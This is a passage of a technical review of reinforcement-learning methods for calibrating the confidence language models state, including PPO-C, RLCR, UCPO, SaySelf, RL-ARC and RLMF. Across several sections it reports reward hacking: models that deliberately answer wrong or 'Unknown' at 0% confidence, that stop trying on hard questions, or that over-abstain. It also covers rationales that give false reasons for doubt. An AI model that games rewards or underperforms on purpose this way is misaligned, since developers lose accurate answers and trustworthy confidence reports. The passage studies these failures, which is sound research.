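In RLVR, the verifier ignores the confidence a model states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that the reward models used in RLHF do not. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer of each pair is marked as better, and appended a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the copy with 0 to 3. They did so for good and bad answers alike. A policy trained against such a reward model gains by stating a high number whatever it has answered, and the RLHF-trained models that the team examined did crowd their confidence scores near the top of the scale. (The test used numbers, so it doesn't show how reward models treat confident phrasing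 such as "definitely".)

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, both for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm with a critic. PPO-M retrains the reward model. It takes a preferred answer and a rejected one, attaches a high and a low confidence score to each, and minimizes

loss = −log σ[R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)] − log σ[R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)]

where R is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. It needs no answer key, only the preference labels.

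PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score afterwards. It removes the confidence from the text, scores the bare answer to get r̂, and compares r̂ with a running average r̄ of past scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above average gains another point at full confidence and loses a point at zero confidence. An answer that scores 1 point below average loses another point at full confidence and gains a point at zero confidence.

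These are the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | PPO | 76.4% | 0.58 | 0.173 |
| | PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.56 | 0.121 |
| | PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| SciQ (science questions) | PPO | 91.1% | 0.65 | 0.068 |
| | PPO-M | 89.8% | 0.61 | 0.027 |
| | PPO-C | 90.6% | 0.59 | 0.032 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | PPO | 11.0% | 0.50 | 0.884 |
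| | PPO-M | 11.9% | 0.57 | 0.839 |
| | PPO-C | 10.5% | 0.53 | 0.803 |

Both methods lowered ECE on every test here and barely changed accuracy. AUROC fell on SciQ and stayed the same or fell on CommonsenseQA, although Leng and colleagues say that both methods consistently raise it. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence, without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even after training with these methods, they stated about 90% confidence on GSM8K while getting about 10% of the answers right.

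PPO-C's formula explains some of this. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating 1 when it expects its answer to score above average and 0 otherwise. At s = 0 the reward r equals the running average r̄, however bad the answer is. When the model expects to score below average, it can therefore state zero confidence and stop trying to answer well without lowering its reward.

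Later methods such as RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* avoid the reward model's bias by checking whether the answer is correct, so they can train only on questions with checkable answers.

### A price for wrong answers

A different kind of penalty leaves stated confidence out and charges for wrong answers, with silence as the free alternative. Kalai and colleagues choose a threshold t between 0 and 1 and score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering has an expected score of

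p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should stay silent. At t = 0 mistakes are free and the scheme becomes ordinary accuracy. Giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a mistake creates the same incentives on a different scale.

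Penalties for mistakes have a long history in human exams and in statistics. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a model should give its best guess or answer only when it is sure. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold went up, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have received for always answering "I don't know".

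The idea predates the journal article. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had compared models to students who guess on hard exam questions. OpenAI's public summary of that work, which has the same title, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Models can abstain, but to do it well a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its own p, and the negative scores at high penalties suggest that the four models overestimated theirs.

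Some developers' documents contain scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The score gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. It is used in testing, so it doesn't show what Anthropic rewarded in training. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits every threshold between 0 and 1, so it doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

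### From thresholds to a stated confidence

Behavioral calibration means that a model decides whether to answer or abstain according to a threshold the user sets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by two conditions. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, more than 75% of the answers the model gives should be correct, and fewer than 75% of the answers it withholds should be correct. One model should meet both conditions at every threshold without retraining.

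Wu and colleagues' most direct attempt failed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, drawing a random threshold for each problem and stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Rewards followed the threshold scheme. On AIME 2024, the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was still overconfident at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

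GRPO's normalization may also have contributed. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem share one threshold, two are right, six are wrong and none abstains. The rewards then take only two values, which normalization turns into +1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 99. The size of the penalty affects the update only if some attempts abstain.

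Their working method has the model state a confidence q with every answer, and a program withholds the answer if q is below the user's threshold. Training no longer needs to draw thresholds at random, because the reward can average over all of them. An answer with confidence q counts for every threshold up to q and is an abstention, worth 0, for every threshold above it. If each threshold gets the weight 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 over the whole range, a right answer earns

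∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Wu and colleagues reach the same formula by rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1 and weighting the thresholds equally. RLCR can therefore be read as many exams with different penalties, all taken at once and answered with a single number. Half of the total weight falls on exams with thresholds below 0.29, where a mistake loses less than half a point.

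Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0, for users who want a best guess, and near 1, for users who want near certainty. The resulting reward is logarithmic, and it penalizes confident mistakes and right answers given with little confidence more harshly. They clip the confidence at both ends to keep the reward finite.

Their main measure uses the ratio of right to wrong answers among the answers shown. It takes this ratio over all thresholds, divides it by the ratio at t = 0, where the model shows every answer, and takes the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, filtering by confidence multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

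Each model's gain is measured against its own unfiltered answers, and a model that gets more wrong has more to filter out, so the small model's gain doesn't mean that it made fewer mistakes than GPT-5. The small model was also trained for this purpose on maths, while GPT-5 is a general model. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, which were outside its training, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging, but a model that gets most questions wrong can have a low calibration error just by always stating low confidence.

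Wu and colleagues also found a strong alternative to having the model state its confidence, which is to use the output of PPO's critic at the last token of an answer. The critic learns to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the best prediction is the probability that the answer is correct. GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't provide this estimate.

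### A fixed reward for saying "uncertain"

Some methods avoid both numbers and thresholds. They pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5, when the model says it is uncertain. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, argue that under GRPO no fixed amount suits both easy and hard questions. Suppose "uncertain" earns 0.8 and the model makes eight attempts at each of two questions:

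| Eight attempts | Advantage if right | If wrong | If "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question: 6 right, 1 wrong, 1 "uncertain" | +0.46 | −2.59 | −0.15 |
| Hard question: 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 "uncertain" | +1.34 | −0.99 | +0.87 |

On the easy question, the group's mean reward is 0.85, so the cautious attempt falls below average and the update makes it less likely. On the hard question, the mean is 0.425. The three cautious attempts have a total advantage of 2.62, nearly twice the correct attempt's 1.34, so the update mostly pushes the model toward saying "uncertain". As it does so more often, it makes fewer attempts that could find a solution. Lowering the reward for "uncertain" to 0.5 reduces the cautious attempts' total advantage on the hard question to 1.62, below the correct attempt's 1.98, but it also lowers the cautious attempt's advantage on the easy question from −0.15 to −0.90.

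Experiments showed both failures. Qwen3-8B, which already solved about 75% of the maths test problems, still almost never answered "uncertain". Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 19%, came to answer "uncertain" on every training problem when the reward for doing so was 0.5 or more.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as a bias in the advantage, but part of the collapse can be read as the reward working as designed, with a threshold far too strict for a weak model. They show that "uncertain" gets a negative advantage exactly when P_right > r/(1 − r) × P_wrong, where r is the reward for answering "uncertain" and P_right and P_wrong are the shares of right and wrong attempts. In other words, the advantage is negative when more than a fraction r of the attempts that gave an answer are right, which is the rule of the threshold scheme with t = r. With r = 0.5, the model should answer only when it is more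 than 50% likely to be right, so a model that solves 19% of problems should abstain on most of them. The remaining failure is that a model that has stopped trying can't discover which problems it could have solved.

UCPO computes the two kinds of advantage separately. It compares right and wrong attempts only with each other, and gives each "uncertain" attempt the advantage of a right attempt multiplied by a factor γ:

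γ = P_wrong/(P_uncertain + P_wrong) × (1 − P_uncertain) − P_right/(P_right + P_wrong) × P_uncertain

The first part raises the reward for saying "uncertain" when the model makes many mistakes and seldom expresses doubt. The second lowers it when the model usually answers correctly but often says "uncertain". In the easy group above, γ is 0.33 and a cautious attempt gets +0.13. In the hard group, γ is 0.28 and the three cautious attempts get +0.56 each, or 1.69 in total, which is less than the right attempt's 2.00. Cautious attempts now get a positive value in both groups without outweighing the right answer. UCPO discards groups in which no attempt was right or no attempt was wrong.

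After UCPO, 28.5% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave on maths were right, compared with 20.1% after plain GRPO and 24.9% with a fixed reward of 0.5. The F1 score, which also penalizes excessive refusal, was 22.7 for UCPO, 20.1 for GRPO and 9.0 for the fixed reward. On multiple-choice knowledge tests, UCPO raised the share of right answers among those given from 49.3% to 58.6%, but F1 fell from 49.3 to 43.1 because the model declined nearly half of the questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to lucky guesses, which multiple-choice tests reward and UCPO discourages. A disadvantage of UCPO compared with the threshold scheme is that its formula doesn't correspond to any stated penalty for a mistake, so a developer can't derive from it how sure the model should be before it answers.

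### When a deliberate mistake pays better

If a reward counts abstentions as wrong but also asks for a stated confidence, a model can still avoid risk with a deliberate error, or "Unknown", at 0% confidence. RLCR's theorem rules out any gain from this for its own reward, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* works out which other rewards are safe. The paper describes a reward by two functions of the stated confidence q: f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. It sets three conditions for a reward that a model can't game:

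- *Interpretability.* Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- *Proper scoring.* For every chance p of being right, stating q = p gives the highest expected reward.
- *Best effort.* When the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) goes up with p, so a better answer always pays more.

On their own, the logarithmic and Brier scores meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because a model can earn the maximum score of 0 by deliberately answering incorrectly and reporting 0% confidence.

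A reward for correctness closes this loophole only if it is large enough relative to the scoring term. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles RLCR's Brier term, so that f(q) = 1 − 2(1 − q)² and g(q) = −2q². For a question on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, honest effort earns

0.3 × (1 − 2 × 0.49) + 0.7 × (−2 × 0.09) = 0.006 − 0.126 = −0.12

RLCR's reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier term, which is the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If the Brier term is doubled, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true probability of success, p, has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model would get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. At p = 0.3, for example, the honest attempt has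 an expected reward of −0.12, compared with 0.09 under RLCR's own reward. If a full logarithmic term replaces the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p is below about 0.65.

The paper proves that a reward meeting the first two conditions also meets the third if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The doubled Brier reward fails this easy check because at q = 0 it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It equals twice RLCR's reward, minus 1 point for every right answer. Plain RLVR passes because it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, although it doesn't reward honest confidence.

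A second result connects safe rewards to the threshold scheme by showing that the exam with penalties and the scoring rule with a bonus for correctness describe the same family of rewards. Averaging the scheme's scores across thresholds, with any non-negative weights that keep the averages finite, gives a reward that satisfies the conditions in at least their weak form, which allows ties. Conversely, every reward that satisfies them in this form is such an average plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers is at least as large.

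To find out whether models actually exploit the loophole, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source passages from each question at random, and a question becomes harder when the missing passages were relevant. These are the accuracies:

| Reward | Can be gamed? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
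| Correctness plus Brier term (RLCR) | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log term | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log score alone | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, where its chance of being right was more often below the break-even point. The log term lowered accuracy more, which also fits the theory. By the formulas above, the most a model can gain by answering wrong on purpose instead of trying to be right is 0.125 points with the doubled Brier term and 0.31 with the log term. Near the end of training, some models wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. When the reward consisted only of a scoring rule, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets in the study.

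The theory gives little indication of how much gaming will occur. On the original HotpotQA, with its passages intact, accuracy was 65.7% with the correctness reward, 65.1% with the doubled Brier term and 64.7% with the log term. On the hard problems of BigMath, the doubled Brier term made almost no difference (31.9% against 32.3%), though the model got most of them wrong. On DeepMath, a harder collection, both gameable rewards drove accuracy to zero at every difficulty level, including on problems that the model solved 53% of the time when trained with the correctness reward. One possible reason is that early in training, before the model has learned enough, refusing earns more reward than an honest attempt. The team leaves the question of when gaming occurs to future work.

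This kind of drop in accuracy could go unnoticed, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Its calibration may also look excellent, since a wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Measuring accuracy separately for each level of difficulty would reveal the problem, as would counting answers such as "Unknown".

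Whether this behavior is a fault depends on what the developer wanted. With the doubled Brier term, a model that declines every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right is following the policy that the threshold scheme rewards at t = 0.5. But the developer never chose that threshold. It resulted from the weight of the calibration term, in a reward meant to elicit the model's best attempt and a calibrated confidence estimate.

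### Safe rewards that lean toward caution

A reward can punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and still be impossible to game in theory. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* arranges such rewards on a spectrum, according to how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence in each direction. RLCR's reward sits in the middle because it charges both directions equally. At the cautious end is a reward that the team calls the Brier-log hybrid:

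f(q) = q,  g(q) = q + log(1 − q)

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the hybrid reward, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.047. Under RLCR, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04. The hybrid therefore penalizes overconfidence more heavily, but it doesn't push a model to understate its confidence, because stating 70% still earns the highest expected reward. In terms of the threshold scheme, the hybrid weights every threshold equally, whereas RLCR gives less weight to the strict ones.

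The correctness reward, at the other end of the spectrum, does not penalize misstated confidence. Rewards that penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence fall between it and RLCR, and less cautious versions of the hybrid fall between RLCR and the hybrid itself.

Rewards that strictly favor honest confidence numbers can still produce differently calibrated models, because training doesn't always reach the best possible policy and where it stops depends on the reward. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, and measured accuracy minus average confidence. Overconfidence tended to decline as rewards moved from the correctness end toward the cautious end. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was the exception, which the team attributes to the many outputs that broke the required format. The differences are relative, since both RLCR's reward and the hybrid gave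 well-calibrated models on BigMath.

On DeepMath, the rewards that penalize overconfidence led to lower accuracy. With Qwen2.5-3B, the correctness reward reached 53.1% on easy problems and 41.9% on hard ones, while RLCR's reward reached 51.1% and 39.8%. The hybrid reached only 33.1% and 29.2%, although it meets all three conditions and gives the model nothing to gain from a deliberate mistake. The proof shows which policy earns the most reward, but not whether training will find it. The hybrid may make that policy harder to find because it gives little extra reward for a right answer at low confidence. At q = 0.1, a right answer earns only 0.11 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.20 more under RLCR. A model learning hard problems spends much of its training at such confidence levels, where the incentive to answer correctly matters most.

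## Written self-assessment as a source of confidence

A scoring rule rewards an accurate confidence number but doesn't help the model find one. Some methods therefore have the model first write a *self-reflective rationale*, a passage about what it is unsure of and why. Suppose a user asks when the town with the Howard Centre was founded. The model's reasoning might place the centre in Letchworth and conclude that the answer is 1903. The model then writes a rationale explaining that this answer could be wrong because the centre may be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. Finally, it sums up that doubt in a confidence number, say 60%. The rationale lets the user see that they should check where the centre is, which they couldn't learn from the number alone.

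### How SaySelf builds its rationales

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to explain its uncertainty, using data built from its own conflicting answers. They sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions from Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used a second model to measure how similar the responses were in meaning, grouped similar ones into clusters, and kept one response per cluster. They dropped questions that had no correct response among those kept. For the rest, the correct response became the answer to imitate, and its cluster's share of the 100 samples, converted to a scale of 1 to 10, became the target confidence. GPT-4 then compared the kept responses and explained in the first person why the model was uncertain.

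The instructions to GPT-4 include an example about the husband of an actress in the film *Sky High*. In this example, 6% of the samples give the correct response, which names Kelly Preston, while 33% give a wrong one naming Kristen Bell. The example's rationale describes "a high probability that the actress is Kristen Bell, instead of Kelly Preston". Fine-tuning on such cases teaches a model to give one answer and then explain that another is more likely. Because the instructions also forbid mentioning multiple responses, the rationale sounds like introspection, although another model wrote it by comparing many samples. The fine-tuned model has to write its rationale in a single pass, without seeing other samples.

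Xu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with PPO and the reward

R = 1 − 2(c − q)²

with c and q as in RLCR's reward. This is a rescaled Brier score with no separate reward for correctness, so a model could game it with deliberate mistakes. The loophole did no visible damage here. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.1% before reinforcement learning and 35.9% after it, and average accuracy over all six test datasets rose slightly. Training may simply have been too short for the model to find the loophole, since each stage took at most about an hour.

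SaySelf's main calibration result is hard to interpret because its ECE formula averages the absolute gap between confidence and correctness over single answers, without sorting them into bins. Like the absolute gap in DCPO's reward, this measure favors extreme confidence over calibrated confidence. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.356 on HotpotQA, against 0.67 for the untrained model, but a model that stated 0% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.359.

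AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it gives SaySelf better support:

| Version of the model | HotpotQA | Average of five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a confidence | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| SaySelf | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned without rationales | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned without rationales or confidence targets | 0.53 | 0.59 |

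Removing the rationales from the fine-tuning data reduced AUROC to chance. Removing the confidence targets as well raised it to 0.59 on the other datasets. Training on confidence targets without rationales therefore seems to have done harm, and the rationales' apparent benefit may come partly from preventing that harm.

SaySelf also gave lower confidence on questions that have no answer. On a reading test, its average confidence was 74% on answerable questions and 50% on unanswerable ones. This 24-point gap was nearly twice that of the next best method, though 50% is still high for answers that can't be right.

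### How much the analysis adds in RLCR

RLCR's analysis block is also a self-reflective rationale, and Damani and colleagues tested how much it contributes. They told the model trained with RLCR to skip the analysis, and they gave the model trained with plain RLVR the prompt that asks for one. These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Tokens per answer | ECE in other domains | Tokens per answer |
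|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 249 | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 113 | 0.26 | 179 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 224 | 0.39 | 221 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 | 142 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA is 0.28 lower than RLVR's. The analysis lowers it by another 0.06 but more than doubles the length of the output. Prompting the RLVR model for an analysis lowers its ECE by only 0.03, so a prompt is a poor substitute for training. Accuracy on HotpotQA was between 61.7% and 63.0% in all four versions.

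The ablation removes the analysis only at inference. The model was trained to write an analysis before stating its confidence, so skipping it put the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained from the start to state its confidence directly might do better than 0.09, which would mean the analysis contributes even less. But practice in writing analyses may also have improved the confidence numbers the model gives without them. Settling this would require a separate training run.

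Damani and colleagues also sampled several analyses of the same answer and found that the resulting confidences were usually similar. This suggests that the exact wording of an analysis matters less than the question and the answer, though the different analyses may also have raised the same doubts.

The maths variant fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's better-written analyses was also better calibrated than ordinary RLCR outside maths, with an ECE of 0.18 against 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.60. But its accuracy there was 7 points below ordinary RLCR's 50.9%. On maths, its AUROC of 0.78 only matched that of a separately trained classifier, which writes no analysis. The variant did better than the classifier on unfamiliar questions, where the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.55.

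### A second number for the reasoning

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and RLCR's reward doesn't distinguish this from a right answer with sound reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, one that its reasoning is correct and one that its answer is correct. If r is the confidence in the reasoning and q the confidence in the answer, the reward is RLCR's minus a penalty:

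- If the answer is right, the penalty is λ₊(q − r)², so the two confidences should agree.
- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is λ₋r², so confidence in the reasoning should have been low.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set the strength of each part. The verifier still checks only the answer, and nothing in training scores the reasoning.

These are averages for models trained on maths problems:

| Model | Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other domains | AUROC, other domains | ECE, other domains |
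|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison and was slightly more accurate. Lee and Lee attribute this to the information in the reasoning confidence. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the reward pays the model for understating its confidence in the answer. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is then highest at

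q = p / (1 + p(1 − p)),  r = pq

When p = 0.7, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 58% confidence in its answer and 40% in its reasoning. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, even though it contains one. It gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes, because the highest expected reward still rises with p. Pushing confidence down reduces ECE when a model is overconfident, as these models are on unfamiliar questions, but it would harm a model that was already calibrated.

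An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B partly fits this explanation. ECE in other domains was 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers and 0.21 with only the penalty for right answers, about the same as RLCR's 0.20. AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 throughout, so the method lowered the model's confidence without helping it much to tell right answers from wrong ones. In theory, the penalty for wrong answers shouldn't affect q when used alone, since the model can avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning. ECE fell anyway, which suggests that the two numbers move together during training. The higher AUROC of Qwen3-8B (0.69 against 0.66) is better evidence that the second number adds information.

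Lee and Lee also had a language model judge whether the reasoning was correct. By that measure, RL-ARC improved the calibration of the reasoning confidence much more than RLCR did. They warn that such judges make errors.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

RL-ARC still compares confidence with the truth of the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead mainly pursue what they call faithful calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches the agreement among its samples. If a claim recurs in 60% of samples, the model should state 60% confidence, whether or not the claim is true.

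Their method, RLMF, has the model attach a confidence to every sentence of its answer. The trainer computes the share of sentences whose confidence lies close to the agreement among samples, F_true. The model separately predicts that share, F_pred. The accuracy of this self-judgment is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_true)²

When an output is more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences are faithful, F_true is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 1.75. Since even a large error changes the multiplier only slightly, some of the method's effect may come from giving these outputs nearly double weight, whatever the model predicted. The full reward also contains smaller terms for correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

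Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets. To choose the training questions, they asked the model how well its wording would match its inner confidence, ranked the questions by its answers, and took half from the top and half from the bottom. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 0.60 to 0.77, while RLMF raised it to 0.84. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning alone lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.51, while RLMF raised it to 0.83. The reported gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where the standard method had made faithfulness worse, and the gain on Llama was 9%.

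After training, another language model can turn the confidence percentages into phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". Human raters preferred the resulting text to an earlier method's output in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness. Readers may find such phrases easier to use than a percentage after every sentence.

Faithfulness, like sample agreement, does not detect consistent errors. A model that names the same wrong city in every sample and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful. Faithfulness can also conflict with calibration to correctness during training. When RLMF replaced standard reinforcement learning on Llama, the Brier score comparing sample agreement with correctness worsened from 0.20 to 0.26, though on Qwen it improved from 0.26 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice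 to the developer.

### When a fluent rationale is wrong about the model

The hardest case for written self-assessment is a plausible rationale that gives the wrong reason for doubt. Suppose a model answers 1903 to the question about the Howard Centre, writes that it is unsure of the location, and states 40% confidence. When sampled repeatedly, however, it always places the centre in Letchworth, and only the year varies. If 40% is the right confidence, SaySelf and RLCR reward this output as much as one with an accurate explanation and the same number, because they score the rationale only through that number. A user who checks the location then finds it correct and trusts the year, which is the uncertain part of the answer.

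Xu and colleagues tested for this by sampling more responses from each model and having GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how well the rationales explained the disagreements. SaySelf scored 8.3 on HotpotQA, against 6.5 for the untrained model. Two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.89). SaySelf scored only 5.5 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions leave few distinct responses to compare. This test would catch the false doubt about the Howard Centre, because the samples would all agree on Letchworth. But it would miss a mistake shared by every sample, and individual rationales can be wrong even when the average score is high.

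A confidence statement, true or not, can also change what a model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let models reason about a question and then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models continued from that sentence and either answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two question sets, they called a tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

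These changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay had recorded which problems each model could solve alone, and they counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it failed or to its own answer on one it solved. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 points more than random selection would give. The experiment's design partly accounts for this result, because every problem got the same two sentences and a model that always obeyed them would do no better than random. The models did have some information about which problems they couldn't solve, since without an inserted sentence they called the tool more often on those problems, by a median of 5.6 points.

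If a false rationale affects a confidence number as strongly as these sentences affected tool use, a fluent mistake in the text could distort an otherwise accurate number. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the researchers wrote the sentences and measured tool calls. It does show that a change in behavior after a statement of doubt is not evidence that the doubt was justified.

Written self-assessment may also leave out useful information. *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR's stated confidence with the output of an estimator, a second language model trained as a classifier. The estimator's AUROC was higher by 0.16 in the training domain and by 0.08 in other domains. Damani and colleagues had found the opposite outside the training domain, and overfitting may explain the difference. When Xu, Wang and colleagues trained the estimator for longer,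 its Brier score in other domains worsened from 0.184 to 0.258.

Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representations contain more information about correctness than its written output does. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the estimator is a full model trained on right and wrong answers and may have learned to grade them itself. In Damani and colleagues' tests, a simple probe of the answering model's own activations did much worse than a full classifier. A more relevant result for written rationales is that the estimator usually did worse on RLCR's outputs, which include a written analysis, than on RLVR's, which don't. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the self-assessment may dilute the signals in the original reasoning.

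IPoET makes the reasoning more informative without asking the model for a self-assessment. It uses a second model, the estimator, to predict whether an answer is right. Training alternates between the estimator, which learns from fresh outputs, and the answering model, which is trained with RLCR's reward formula, with the estimator's prediction replacing the stated confidence. The answering model therefore gets a higher reward when the estimator can predict from its output whether the answer is right. IPoET had the best AUROC and Brier score in all four comparisons on the training domain, though its AUROC was at most 0.043 higher than that of an estimator trained on ordinary RLVR outputs. Users get a number without an explanation, and the developer has to run a second model.

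Some evidence also favors letting a model write more before it reports its confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) finds that reasoning helps reveal a model's confidence signals, and advises developers to allow enough computation before they trust a self-reported number. Damani and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies in which slow, introspective reasoning improved calibration, although one also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident. In Damani and colleagues' own ablation, writing an analysis helped with or without calibration training.

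Extra reasoning improves a model's written report of its confidence, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that reasoning tends to push token probabilities toward 1. A developer who relies on those probabilities may therefore find them less useful as a measure of confidence when the model reasons more.

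## Entropy and the model's own certainty as a reward

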